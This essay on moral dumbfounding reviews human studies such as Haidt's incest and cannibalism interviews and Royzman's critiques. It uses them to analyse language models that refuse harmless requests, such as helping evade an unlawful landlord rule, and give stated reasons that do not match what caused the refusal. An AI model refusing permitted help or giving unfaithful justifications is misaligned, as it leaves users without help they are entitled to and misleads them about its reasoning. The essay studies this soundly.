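# Moral dumbfounding and after-the-fact moral reasoning as a human precedent for AI objections

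## What it means for a stated reason to be the real one

Moral dumbfounding occurs when someone keeps a moral judgment but cannot give reasons to support it. Psychologists have studied it mostly with stories about acts that shock people but hurt nobody. Their results have become major evidence in a dispute over whether people reason their way to moral judgments or reach the judgments first and look for reasons afterwards. A similar dispute has since arisen about AI language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models refuse some requests and often give reasons, which may have little to do with what produced the refusal.

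Suppose a woman hears that a family ate its dead pet dog. She says this was wrong because the meat could have made the children ill. The person telling the story explains that the family cooked the meat thoroughly and nobody fell ill. She accepts this and still says it was wrong.

Suppose a tenant's landlord forbids visitors of one nationality, a plainly unlawful rule. She asks a language model how to let a friend in by the back door without the landlord finding out. The model refuses, citing the danger to the other residents if a stranger gets in through an unlocked door. When she replies that the other flats are empty and that she will lock the door herself, the model refuses again.

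The tenant case is invented, and the woman is a composite of reactions described in Haidt's *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001). In one study, most participants said that harmless offences such as eating a dead pet had hurt nobody, but they usually condemned the acts anyway. Readers of a story about a brother and sister who sleep together pointed to dangers that the story had already ruled out.

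In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) gave 1,290 synthetic requests for help evading rules to 18 language model configurations. When the rule was indefensible, the models withheld the help in 75.4 percent of cases, either by declining or by offering sympathy and other routes instead. The rate was still 59.6 percent when a helpful answer required no knowledge that was dangerous in itself. These percentages don't show which feature of a request produced a refusal, because the dangerous and harmless requests differed in other ways too. In one case, a landlord wanted tenants to log the visitors of a Somali family, and a tenant asked how to send fake "all clear" reports to the landlord's app. The model declined. Its stated reason was that this would create false records.

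### Causal and justifying reasons

A reason for a judgment can be causal, meaning that it produced the judgment, or justifying, meaning that it would make the judgment right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the difference with a tax on sugary drinks. Reducing child obesity may be a good reason for the tax, but the government introduces it because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. By contrast, Othello's belief that Desdemona has been unfaithful explains why he kills her, but nothing justifies the killing.

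Philosophers draw a finer distinction between the consideration that an agent takes to favour an act and the fact that explains the act. When Othello kills Desdemona, the first is her supposed infidelity and the second is his belief in it. It is disputed whether a language model takes any consideration to favour an act. We can discuss the causal reasons for a refusal without settling this, since a refusal has causes whether or not anyone is weighing considerations.

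The danger to the other residents is a justifying reason for refusing the tenant's first request, because an unlocked back door puts them at risk. Her second message removes the danger but the model still refuses, so the danger is unlikely to be the causal reason. Something in both messages probably caused the refusals, perhaps the phrase about the landlord not finding out, which resembles many requests that a model ought to refuse. If that resemblance was the cause, it doesn't justify refusing, because the landlord has no right to enforce the rule. The stated reason would then be a sound justification for the first refusal but a false account of its cause.

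The difference matters to the tenant because she took the stated reason to be the causal one, and answering it changed nothing. People can argue with an objection only if it rests on the reason it cites.

### How a language model comes to refuse

Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. They then train it further on examples of suitable replies and on feedback. People or other models rate its answers, and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The model learns to refuse at this later stage. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models whose training examples contained a statement of refusal alone, a rationale alone, or both. When the examples contain both, a model can learn the refusal and the usual reasons for it as parts of one kind of text. A rater who sees only the reply cannot check whether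 the rationale matches the computation that led to the refusal.

Pattison and colleagues note that the training also leads models to refuse harmless requests that share surface features with harmful ones. As suggested above, the tenant's case may have this kind of cause.

In the tests reported in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), three older models mostly refused without giving a reason, including GPT-4o, which did so 92 percent of the time. Such a refusal may be unhelpful, but it cannot misstate its own cause because it doesn't state one.

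Many current models also write out a chain of thought, which is working that they produce before the answer. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres, a model might write that the squares of the legs add up to 169, so the third side is 13 and the perimeter is 30. For refusals, this text may be less of a record of how the model reached its answer than it appears to be. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that in one model, trained to imitate a larger one, the very start of the chain largely determined whether the model would refuse the harmful requests under study.

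### Faithful explanations

An explanation is faithful when the stated reason correctly reports what produced the judgment or refusal. A plausible explanation can still be wrong about the cause. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) adopts a definition by the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu that distinguishes an accurate description of a model's decision process from a good argument for the answer. In the terms used above, faithfulness concerns only causal reasons. A sincere explanation can also be unfaithful. The woman in the first case may honestly believe that the children's health moved her, even if something else did.

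Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out four conditions for a faithful chain of thought:

- Causal relevance: the steps matter to the answer. If someone can replace a step with its negation and the answer stays the same, the step was idle.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion comes from the written reasoning. Suppose that the prompt for the triangle problem includes the false hint that 5, 12 and 13 add up to 32. A model that copies the 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint has written a chain that hides where the answer came from.
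- Completeness: the text discloses every critical cause. It need not list every internal operation.
- Soundness: the reasoning meets the proper standards, such as those of logic or law.

The fourth condition fits badly with the others. Barez and colleagues say that it is not strictly required, since a model can reason incorrectly, but then call the four jointly necessary. For refusals, it is better left out. If a model refused the tenant because her wording resembled that of fraudsters, a faithful explanation would give that as the reason, however bad it is. Requiring soundness would confuse what caused the refusal with what could justify it.

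Whether a stated reason counts as the real one also depends on the standard used. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) distinguishes an explanation that reflects the decision process from one on which the decision causally depends. Only text that comes before the answer can meet the second, stricter standard. If a reply opens with a refusal and then gives a reason, writing the reason cannot have caused the refusal, but the reason may still describe the cause correctly. The same is true of a person who gives a verdict at once and explains it a minute later.

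### The removal test

The tenant has already carried out a rough version of the most direct check on a stated reason. The removal test takes away the feature that someone cites as the reason and checks whether the verdict changes. A model's replies vary from run to run, so the result is a difference between two probabilities:

P(refuse | cited feature present) − P(refuse | cited feature absent)

Suppose the model refuses the tenant's first request in 92 runs out of 100, and refuses the version with empty flats and a locked door in 88 out of 100. The difference is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04. A value close to 1 would mean that the refusal depended almost entirely on the danger. A value of 0.04 means that the danger made almost no difference, and with so few runs even that could be chance. Studies of human judges measure condemnation instead of refusal, and compare the rates between groups of people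 or in the same people before and after the correction.

The test assumes that an explanation should help an observer predict what happens next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines a faithful explanation in similar terms, as one that helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Anyone who believed the tenant's first reply would have predicted help once the flats were empty.

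Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, give the comparison a fuller mathematical form. For each feature of a question, they measure how much the model's distribution of answers shifts when only that feature changes, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. They also measure how often the model's explanations cite the feature as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between these two measures across the features, so it is high when the model cites the features that affect its answers and omits those that don't. In their opening example, GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, chose between two candidates for a nursing job. It preferred the second candidate, a woman, 74 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the second candidate, now a man, only 30 percent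 of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender. Removing only the features it cited would not have revealed gender's influence.

A stated reason can be real even if removing it barely changes the verdict, because another feature may have been enough to produce it on its own. If the danger and the concealment were each enough to make the model refuse the tenant, removing only the danger would change nothing, even though the danger was a real cause. Researchers can test for this by removing each feature separately and then both together, and seeing which combinations still lead to a refusal.

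The more serious condition is that the judge must believe the feature is gone. The new version of the request has to state that the other flats in the house are empty, because a model may still assume that people live in them if the request just leaves them out. Even then, the judge may not believe it. The woman may suspect that undercooked meat does its damage later, and a model has only the tenant's word that nobody else lives in the house. A judge who still expects harm and still objects is being consistent.

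An experiment can greatly understate how much a reason matters if the model doesn't believe the assurance meant to remove it. Suppose the model believes an assurance that no one will get hurt in only one run in ten, and responds in the other nine as if nothing had changed. An average difference of 0.04 across all the runs would then correspond to a difference of 0.40 in the runs where the model believed the assurance. Any experiment meant to remove a reason therefore needs a separate check on what the person or model judging the case believed, such as asking how likely it is that anyone will get hurt.

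Pattison and colleagues dealt with a related difficulty by screening their requests. They rejected cases that depended on facts a reader could not assess, such as a rancher's claims that a permit takes 30 days and that he is losing a calf every night. They also rejected scenarios so contrived that a model might take them for a test. This screening makes it more likely that a model believes the request, but does not establish that it does.

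*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that tests of this kind show only whether a model's answers and explanations are consistent with each other, and don't examine the internal process. That is correct, and it limits what a good result can prove. A bad result is more informative. If the danger is gone, the model detects this, no other sufficient reason is present, and it still refuses at the same rate, then the danger was not producing the refusals, whatever the internal process.

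### Rationalism and intuitionism

In moral psychology, rationalism is the view that people reach moral judgments mainly by reasoning and reflection. Intuitionism is the view that moral intuitions, verdicts that appear in the mind without awareness of the steps behind them, come first and directly cause the judgments. Haidt compares the person in the rationalist picture to a judge who weighs harm and fairness before ruling and does not condemn if no evidence supports it. In his own intuitionist picture, the person is like a lawyer building a case for a client they already have. He says this describes how people judge, not how they should.

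The two views imply different results for the removal test. If reasoning about harm produced the woman's verdict, the verdict should weaken once she accepts that there was no harm. If an intuition produced it, she may keep the verdict even after giving up every reason she offered.

From outside, the model's second refusal looks much like a person's. Training on human text and human feedback shapes models to produce writing that, according to *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), "mimics human moral rationalization". The paper does not claim that human and model judgment share a structure, and similar wording is weak evidence that they do. When a model cites harm and still refuses after the harm is removed, is the gap between its verdict and its reason a fault peculiar to machines, or the same one that is ordinary in people?

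## The experiments on moral dumbfounding

Whether this gap is ordinary in people depends partly on how often studies find it. For almost two decades, the direct evidence came from one set of interviews with about 30 students. Later studies are larger, but they report rates from zero to more than half, mostly because researchers disagree about what to count as dumbfounding.

### Harmless offences in Brazil and the United States

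Haidt came across dumbfounding while studying whether morality really varies between cultures, a question on which the psychologists Elliot Turiel and Richard Shweder disagreed. His doctoral research tested this with stories about acts that would offend people without hurting anyone, and Haidt, Koller and Dias published the results in 1993 as *Affect, Culture, and Morality*. In one story, a family eats its pet dog after a car has killed it. In another, someone cuts up the participant's national flag (Brazilian or American) and cleans the bathroom with it. In a third, a brother and sister kiss on the mouth.

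In *Moral Psychology*, an annotated list of his papers, Haidt writes that the study strongly supported Shweder. Judgments varied by culture, and they differed more between social classes within each country than between the two countries.

Most participants condemned these acts without seeing a victim, so their judgments seemed to depend on something other than harm. In Haidt's 2001 article, whether people said it would bother them to watch an act predicted their moral judgment better than their claims about harm did. This is a correlation, and the causation could run in either direction, since someone who already thinks it wrong to cut up a flag will probably dislike watching it. The finding still counts against the idea that people condemn these acts because they have worked out that somebody suffers.

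When the researchers asked for a justification, some participants in both countries only repeated the verdict. McHugh (2018), in *"It's wrong but I can't explain why!" Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement*, quotes the reply "Because it's wrong to eat your dog". This is an unsupported declaration, a justification that only restates the verdict. He also quotes "Because you're not supposed to cut up the flag", which could be another way of saying that the act is wrong, or could cite a rule that the speaker considers a good reason. Researchers still disagree about how to classify such replies, and their choice greatly affects the results.

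### The interviews of 2000

In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) set out to produce such reactions in undergraduates at the University of Virginia. McHugh gives a final sample of 30, but the sample is 31 in other accounts.

The best known of their stories concerns Julie and Mark, a brother and sister travelling in France during their college holidays. One night, alone in a cabin near a beach, they decide it would be interesting and fun to make love. Julie already takes the contraceptive pill, and Mark uses a condom as well. They enjoy it but decide not to do it again. They keep the night secret, and it makes them feel closer to each other.

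Nearly every detail in the story blocks an objection. The contraception addresses the worry about a child with birth defects, and the closeness addresses the worry about the siblings' relationship. The researchers expected people to judge at once that the act was wrong and then find that the usual reason, harm, was missing. They wrote a second story on the same plan. Jennifer, who works in a medical school's pathology laboratory, takes home a piece of flesh from a human body donated for research, then cooks and eats it.

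For comparison, the participants also judged the case of Heinz, who steals a drug to save his dying wife. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg had used this story to study moral reasoning. It sets two people's interests against each other, so there are plenty of arguments for both sides.

The experimenter also asked participants to do two things. In one task, the experimenter asked the participant to drink some juice, dipped a sterilized cockroach into it, and asked the participant to drink again. In the other, the participant could earn two dollars by signing a sheet of paper and then tearing it up. The sheet sold the participant's soul, after death, to Scott Murphy, the experimenter, with a note at the bottom that this was not a legal or binding contract. Neither task was obviously dangerous, so a participant who refused would have the same difficulty explaining why.

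In the interview, the participant either heard a story and judged the act in it, or decided whether to do what the experimenter asked. The experimenter then played devil's advocate and argued against whatever the participant had said. The researchers filmed the discussion. Afterwards the participant filled in a questionnaire about how confident, confused and irritated they felt, and how much their judgment came from reasoning or from a gut feeling. The researchers presented the tasks in one of two orders, in case an earlier task affected a later one.

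They then counted participants' statements and compared the Heinz story with each of the other tasks. *Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of university lecture slides, quotes the main findings from the manuscript. Participants made the fewest unsupported declarations about the Heinz story and significantly more about the incest story. They also often admitted that they thought an act was wrong but couldn't explain why. These admissions were rarest for the Heinz story and significantly more common for the incest story, the cannibalism story and the sale of the soul.

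McHugh points out a flaw in the comparison. Most participants thought Heinz had done nothing wrong, but they condemned Julie, Mark and Jennifer. People may find it harder to defend calling an act wrong than calling it permissible, whether or not the act hurt anyone. A better control would have been a harmful act that participants also condemned, such as a version of the incest story in which Mark had pressured Julie into sex. If people defended that verdict easily but still struggled with the original, its lack of harm would be the likely explanation.

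According to the figures usually quoted for the incest story, 20 percent of participants called the act acceptable at first and 32 percent did at the end. In a group this small, 20 percent is 6 people out of 30, and 32 percent is closest to 10 out of 31. About four more people accepted the act after the discussion than before it, so the experimenter's arguments had some effect.

The remaining 68 percent are the participants who did not end up calling the act acceptable, and they may not all have been dumbfounded. The figure would include anyone who still had a reason, such as the belief that Julie would come to regret the night. It would also include anyone who had not made up their mind, or who thought the experimenter's arguments were bad but was tired of the conversation. Björklund and colleagues reported how many participants admitted to having no reason. According to McHugh, they never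 stated how many they classified as dumbfounded, or which response would have put someone in that class.

The study never went through peer review. Lund University in Sweden issued it as a 29-page research report, and the same work circulated as an unpublished manuscript from the University of Virginia, with Haidt's name first. In a foreword, Haidt said he hadn't submitted it to a journal because it was a description of an interesting phenomenon. That description is fair. The interviews show that some people, when pressed by an experimenter, say they can't explain a moral judgment, but the sample is much too small to show how common this is.

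### What counts as being dumbfounded

The original definition of moral dumbfounding is "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a judgment without supporting reasons". McHugh argues that only keeping the judgment and lacking reasons for it are essential. He notes that the words "stubborn" and "puzzled" never appear in the manuscript after the abstract. Anyone who keeps a judgment after losing every argument for it will look stubborn to whoever is arguing against them. People may be puzzled when they notice that they have run out of reasons, but they could also fail to notice, or not mind.

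This simplification is sensible, and most later researchers have adopted something like it, but it makes a large difference to how many participants meet the definition. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) kept the full definition and found that one participant, or 1.9 percent of their sample, met it. Their wider criticisms concern whether participants really lack reasons.

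Even the simpler definition is hard to apply, because researchers can't observe the absence of a reason and have to infer it from what people say or do. The clearest sign is an admission, such as "I know it's wrong but I can't think why". An unsupported declaration is weaker evidence, because someone who says "it's just wrong" may be unable or unwilling to explain, or may think that no explanation is needed.

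McHugh mentions a Scottish Parliament committee that took less than a minute in January 2016 to reject a petition to legalize incest between consenting adults. The members did not debate it, and said only that there was no public interest in taking it further. Nobody pressed them for their reasons, so we can't tell whether they had excellent ones or none. Experimenters have to press people in order to distinguish a failure to give reasons from a refusal to give them.

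Haidt and Hersh (2001), in *Sexual Morality*, used a looser measure of dumbfounding. They interviewed American liberals and conservatives about homosexual acts, unusual forms of masturbation and incest, and counted stuttering and saying "I don't know" as signs of dumbfounding, along with admissions that one could not explain an answer. Conservatives showed more of these signs than liberals. Haidt adds in his notes that the two groups differed most over homosexuality and much less over consensual incest. That may be because liberals tended not to condemn homosexuality, so they had nothing to justify. Talking to a stranger about masturbation is also embarrassing, and embarrassment can make people stutter even when they have reasons for their views, so a count that includes stuttering will probably be too high.

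### Measuring it in larger groups

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, were the first to test how reliably experimenters can produce the effect. They used four stories: Heinz, Julie and Mark, the cannibalism story, and one in which someone pushes a man off a bridge to stop a trolley from killing five people. They also recorded the two main signs of dumbfounding separately, which makes their results much easier to interpret than the original ones.

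Their first study repeated the interviews. Participants admitted to having no reason at a rate of 17 percent and made unsupported declarations at a rate of 9 percent, though the rates differed between stories. Even if the two responses never overlapped, the combined rate would be about 26 percent, far below the 68 percent that a careless reading of the original study would suggest.

For their second study, they moved the task to a computer and let participants choose an unsupported declaration from a list of answers. The rates were high for every story. But choosing "it's just wrong" from a list differs from being reduced to saying it in an argument. It takes one click, and people with a good reason might choose it to avoid writing that reason down.

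The third study replaced that option with an admission of having no reason. After reading a series of counterarguments, participants saw a statement defending the act and a question about how it could be wrong. They could answer that nothing was wrong with it, that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason, or that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason. Those who claimed to have a reason then had to write it down. In a college sample, 20 percent admitted they couldn't think of a reason. In a sample from MTurk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, 16 percent did. The researchers found that some of the written reasons only restated the verdict. Counting these along with the admissions raised the rates to 32 and 24 percent.

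So on the broader count, at least a third of the dumbfounding came from people who said they had a reason. Whether it should count as dumbfounding depends on what they meant by answers like "because it's incest", and the written answers alone don't show that. If they were only repeating that the act was incest, they had no reason and either didn't realize it or wouldn't admit it. If they meant that incest breaks a rule that needs no further defence, they did give a reason, though not one that would persuade the experimenter.

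Counting only the participants who admit to having no reason may well underestimate dumbfounding. In the interviews, dumbfounded participants fell silent for longer, expressed more doubt, and tried more often to come up with a reason. They evidently disliked being dumbfounded, and people who dislike it will look for a way out. On a computer, the easiest way out is to claim to have a reason and then type something. But the figure could also be too high, because a participant who has a reason but doubts it is good enough to qualify as "valid" may choose the admission out of modesty.

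### Making reasons harder to find

Researchers can also study dumbfounding by trying to cause more of it with cognitive load, which is extra mental work that uses up part of a person's attention, such as keeping a long number in mind. If people reach the verdict quickly and without effort, and need effort only to find reasons, people under load should give the same verdict but fewer reasons. If they reach the verdict by reasoning, load should affect the verdict too.

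Haidt and Björklund reported the first pattern in a 2008 book chapter. When they repeated the interviews with half of the participants under cognitive load, they found more dumbfounding but no change in people's judgments or in how easily the experimenter could persuade them. The sentence reporting this, quoted in the lecture slides, gives no sample size or rates, and the 2000 manuscript does not include the study. The result fits the theory well but deserves little weight, because nobody outside the research team can inspect it.

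McHugh's thesis contains four studies of cognitive load, first with a college sample and then with people online. In three more studies, he tried to make reasons easier to find, for instance by asking participants to take a more distant perspective. If dumbfounding comes from a conflict between a quick verdict and a slow search for reasons, cognitive load should increase it and a more distant perspective should reduce it. He judged the evidence across the seven studies to be weak, both for this explanation and for a rival one.

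In 2023, McHugh and colleagues published a preregistered test, for which they had committed to a hypothesis and an analysis before collecting the data. The claim in its title, *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task*, is narrower than Haidt and Björklund's. Someone who stops giving reasons may admit to having none or may decide that nothing was wrong, and is dumbfounded only if they still condemn the act.

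### Samples outside the West

Until 2023, everyone in these experiments came from Western countries, apart from the Brazilians in the early study. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave the computer task to students in China, to Indians mostly living in India, and to a mixed group from 24 countries, mostly in the Middle East and North Africa. They counted only admissions of having no reasons as dumbfounding. To avoid giving offence, they replaced the incest and cannibalism stories for the mixed group with the one about the family that eats its dog and one about a man who promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave and then doesn't.

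The table gives the percentage of each sample that called the act wrong and admitted to having no reason.

| Story | China (42 people) | India (181) | Mixed group (253) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz steals a drug | 19 | 11 | 12 |
| Man pushed in front of a trolley | 21 | 26 | 19 |
| Julie and Mark | 17 | 18 | – |
| Cannibalism | 31 | 24 | – |
| Family eats its dog | – | – | 16 |
| Broken promise | – | – | 9 |

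Another 123 Chinese students read only the cannibalism story, and 38 percent of them made the admission. Some members of the mixed group skipped stories, so the rates among those who answered are up to four percentage points higher than those in the table.

These percentages include people who saw nothing wrong with the act and so had no condemnation to defend. In the Indian sample, 72 of the 181 participants ended up saying that Julie and Mark had done nothing wrong. Of the 109 who said it was wrong, 33 couldn't give a reason. That is 30 percent of those who condemned the act, compared with 18 percent of the whole sample. The higher figure is the relevant one for a theory about how people come to condemn things, but it still means that most people who condemned the siblings believed they could say why.

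The trolley results are the most surprising. This story produced the most admissions in the Indian sample and in the mixed group, although pushing a man to his death is about as harmful as an act can be, which gives anyone who condemns it an obvious reason. Participants may have lacked an answer to the argument on the screen, that one death is better than five. If so, some of those who chose "I can't think of a reason" probably meant that they couldn't think of one that would defeat the argument. The same could be true of some people who gave that answer about Julie and Mark, and the task can't distinguish them from people who had no reason at all.

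The trolley case also makes it harder to argue that dumbfounding is specific to harmless taboos. McHugh and colleagues compared the incest and cannibalism stories with the Heinz and trolley stories and found no significant difference between the two pairs in either China or India. Heinz alone produced significantly fewer admissions than expected in India, much as in the original interviews, but that may have more to do with the Heinz story than with any general difference between harmful and harmless acts.

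The researchers also report that 256 out of 513 people, or almost half, made the admission at least once. But the four samples add up to 599 people, which makes it 43 percent. Either figure is bound to be higher than the rate for a single story, because most participants had four chances. If the answers to different stories were unrelated, we would expect 59 percent of people to make at least one admission, based on the Indian rates, but 49 percent did. The admissions were therefore somewhat concentrated in the same people. Some participants may be worse at finding reasons, or more willing to admit that they have none.

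The paper tests only whether each rate is greater than zero, and a few careless clicks would be enough to pass that test. The rates are too high for carelessness to be the whole explanation, particularly for the cannibalism story. But all the participants had links to universities, and the Indian and mixed groups answered in English, so we can't infer much from the results about how common dumbfounding is in any of these countries. The results do make it unlikely that dumbfounding is limited to Western students.

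### One sample, several rates

Henderson's (2024) master's thesis from Auckland, *Impact of Religiosity on Moral Dumbfounding*, shows most clearly how much the results depend on the measure. He analysed 116 people's answers to the incest, dog and promise stories to test whether religious people, who can appeal to purity as well as harm, would be dumbfounded less often. He found no significant relationship between religiosity and dumbfounding. The counterarguments had almost no effect on how wrong people thought the incest or eating the dog was.

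On the incest story, 15 of the 116 participants (12.9 percent) admitted to having no reason, which is close to the earlier results. Three researchers then read the written reasons and counted anyone whose reason was a logical fallacy as dumbfounded. Many of the answers were circular, such as "incest is wrong because it is incest." The dumbfounding rate rose to 51.7 percent on this story, and from 14 to 54.4 percent on the story about the family that ate its dog.

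The higher figures count people who give bad arguments as having no reason, which doesn't fit the definition of moral dumbfounding. Henderson's list of fallacies included appeals to what is normal, so a person who condemns incest because their society forbids it counts as having no reason. The figures do show that many people who claim to have a reason can't give one that would withstand careful criticism.

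Henderson also tried a stricter count. He asked participants whether they could believe that the night would have no bad consequences for Julie and Mark or those close to them, and whether it would damage the pair's relationship or change how they felt about each other. He removed anyone who gave even one answer suggesting harm. Of the 116 participants, that left none dumbfounded by the incest story and two by each of the other stories. In his view, the people he had removed were reasoning post hoc, because they had failed to come up with a reason themselves and then agreed with one when they saw it. A critic could reply that they had believed in the harm all along, and that the questions only helped them put it into words.

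## Whether dumbfounded people really lack reasons

Nine years before Henderson's thesis, Royzman and colleagues asked students much the same questions about whether sex between the siblings Julie and Mark would cause any harm. Contrary to Henderson, they concluded that people who expected harm had a reason to condemn the siblings, and that the original interview stopped them from using it.

They illustrate the problem with Cassie, who eats tuna only if catching it puts no dolphins at risk. Her colleague Bernie gives her a tin without the usual label and tells her he has researched the brand and found it safe for dolphins. Cassie understands this but still refuses the tin. She may doubt Bernie's ability to do the research, or have a rule against accepting presents at work. Her refusal lacks a reason only if she believes Bernie completely and cares only about the dolphins. Likewise, to show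 that someone condemns Julie and Mark for no reason, an experimenter has to establish that the person believes the night was harmless and that harm was their only objection.

### Objections that don't depend on harm

The philosopher Daniel Jacobson argues that there is plenty to condemn in the siblings' behaviour even if it turned out well. McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations* (2020), report that he calls it risky, "reckless and licentious". Julie and Mark could not have known that the night would bring them closer, and they risked a lifelong bond for an evening's fun. In Jacobson's view, the contraception is a distraction, because pregnancy was never the main danger. Recklessness is also a fault of character, whatever happens afterwards. Someone could also object that the siblings broke a rule that holds in every case, or one that families are better off following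 without exception. Jacobson similarly objects to Jennifer's meal because, if people heard about it, fewer of them would leave their bodies to the laboratory.

The experimenter's standard reply, that no harm was done, doesn't answer any of these objections. A student who thinks the siblings were reckless learns only that they were lucky. Jacobson suggests that if she then stops arguing, she may simply have given in to the person in charge.

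Royzman and colleagues add that the two sides may have been arguing about different things. A student who brings up inbreeding may mean that it is why we have a rule against incest, not that Julie will have a baby. If so, mentioning the condom doesn't answer the student's argument, just as pointing out that the road was empty doesn't answer someone who defends speed limits.

They also accuse the original researchers of not counting some reasons as reasons. When a participant refused the juice with the sterilized cockroach, the experimenter explained that the insect carried no disease, and took further refusals as a sign of dumbfounding. But drinking the juice is unpleasant, which is reason enough to refuse it, just as pain is reason enough to refuse a mild electric shock. In the incest interview, the experimenter told participants that an act isn't wrong just because it is disgusting. Yet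 a questionnaire that Haidt and others later developed to measure moral values includes the statement that people shouldn't do disgusting things even if nobody gets hurt. The experimenter would have told anyone who agreed with that statement that their reason didn't count.

All this shows that good objections were available, but whether the participants had any of them in mind depends on what they believed.

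### What students believed about the harm

In the first of three studies, Royzman and colleagues had 24 students read the story and rate, from 0 to 100, how believable they found four claims about the siblings. The researchers did not ask them whether the siblings had done wrong. The students believed that Julie and Mark would keep the secret (an average rating of 83). They doubted that the pair would never do it again (37), that the relationship would not suffer (24.75), and that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them (20). Every student rated at least one claim 40 or lower.

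A low rating doesn't quite mean that the reader expects harm. Nobody believes that a man could wake up as an insect, but readers can follow a story in which he does and judge how his family treats him. Royzman and colleagues reply that people are bad at setting aside what they believe about the world. They cite a 1980 experiment in which participants read cases suggesting that risk-takers make either good or bad firefighters. The experimenters then thoroughly discredited the cases, but this hardly affected the participants' later judgments. If people keep a belief about firefighters that they have only just formed, they are unlikely to drop a lifelong belief about incest because an experimenter asks them to.

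The second study was an interview like the original one, with 28 students. Of these, 21 said what the siblings did was not OK. They picked their reasons from a printed list and could add others. The list separated harm that will happen from harm that could have happened, because saying that everything turned out fine answers only the first. It also let students say that they had no strong reason but felt the act was wrong. The experimenter then recited the siblings' precautions and said it was a given that no harm had occurred or would occur.

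Nineteen students heard this speech, and none changed their verdict. Those who condemned the act cited an average of 2.04 reasons from the list before the speech and 0.28 after it. Thirteen now said they had no strong reason, and two others had already said so before the speech. By the usual signs, 15 of the 21 were dumbfounded.

The experimenter then asked what they believed. All 21 said they couldn't believe that the night would have no bad consequences, and 19 also couldn't believe that it would leave the relationship unharmed. The speech had changed what they were willing to say much more than what they thought. Some students even dropped reasons that the speech, which was only about harm, hadn't addressed. Ten had added an objection about moral rules, and seven of them went on to say that they had no strong reason.

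When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency to 17 students, all of them agreed that they had been wrong to give up their harm reasons. Most said they had felt pressed to give them up, or had assumed they were supposed to answer as if no harm had occurred. Royzman and colleagues report that the others, six out of 19, couldn't explain the inconsistency, though they say they asked only 17.

This is good evidence that an interview can produce false signs of dumbfounding, but weaker evidence that the interviews of 2000 did. We don't know exactly what the original experimenter said, and the experimenter in this study was very blunt. It is also easier to admit having no strong reason than to admit having no reason at all. And the students explained themselves just after learning that their answers were inconsistent, so their explanations may be no more reliable than other reasons people come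 up with under questioning.

Five of the seven students who didn't condemn the siblings also couldn't believe that there would be no bad consequences, so expecting bad consequences is evidently not enough to make someone condemn the act. Doubts about the relationship separated the two groups much better. Of the 21 students who condemned the act, 19 had such doubts, compared with only one of the seven who didn't condemn it.

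### From 53 students to one

In the third study, Royzman and colleagues tried to count the people who really had no reason. They surveyed 53 students several times over a semester. In the first survey, 36 students said it was not OK for Julie and Mark to make love. Four weeks later, the students chose between the view that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone and the view that it is wrong in itself. They also said whether they could believe that the night would do no damage. The researchers classed students as having no supporting reason only if they took the harm-only view and believed there was no harm. Fourteen students met both conditions, and four of them had condemned the siblings.

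The researchers interviewed those four. One woman withdrew her condemnation, and another gave up the view that harmless acts are never wrong. One man explained that by "not OK" he meant that society disapproved, not that he did. The other man saw that his answers conflicted, but couldn't or wouldn't change any of them.

| Students who | Number | Share of all 53 |
|---|---|---|
| condemned the act | 36 | 67.9% |
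| and had no supporting reason by the researchers' criteria | 4 | 7.5% |
| and meant that they personally disapproved | 3 | 5.7% |
| and still held to all their answers after the interview | 1 | 1.9% |

Nearly all of the reduction comes from removing 32 people because they agreed with a reason when a survey presented it to them.

The study does support the idea that reasons matter. Only 4 of the 14 students (29 percent) without a supporting reason condemned the siblings, compared with 32 of the other 39 (82 percent). Doubts about the relationship also predicted condemnation better than disgust did. Disgust predicted condemnation on its own, but not significantly once the researchers accounted for those doubts. However, they measured disgust as gagging, nausea and loss of appetite, which may miss people who felt revolted without feeling sick. They also measured it six weeks after the students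 had judged the story.

The interviews are harder to defend. McHugh and colleagues point out that the researchers invited the four students to revise their answers and then confronted those who didn't with the conflict. This put social pressure on the students to be consistent. Critics who object to one interview because pressure may create dumbfounding can't easily rely on another in which pressure may remove it. Still, it was fair to exclude the man who had only been reporting what society thinks.

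Royzman and colleagues report that one case in 53 is not significantly different from zero. This is a strange test, since a single genuine case shows that the rate isn't zero. The lecture notes in *Moral Dumbfounding* similarly object that the study did find someone who was dumbfounded even by its own criteria. The sample is also too small to establish that such people are extremely rare. By the usual 95 percent standard, one case in 53 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10 percent.

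### The risk of harm

People can also accept that nobody got hurt and still object to the risk. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, compare the siblings to a drunk driver who gets home safely. We condemn him because he could have killed someone, even though he didn't. Unlike disbelief, this objection doesn't require rejecting any of the story's assurances.

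To test this, they asked 238 people online to rate how wrong the behaviour in two stories was and how likely it was that it could have had harmful consequences. They made Julie and Mark first cousins so that the ratings would be less lopsided. The two ratings correlated at 0.64 for the cousins story and 0.42 for the cannibalism story, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

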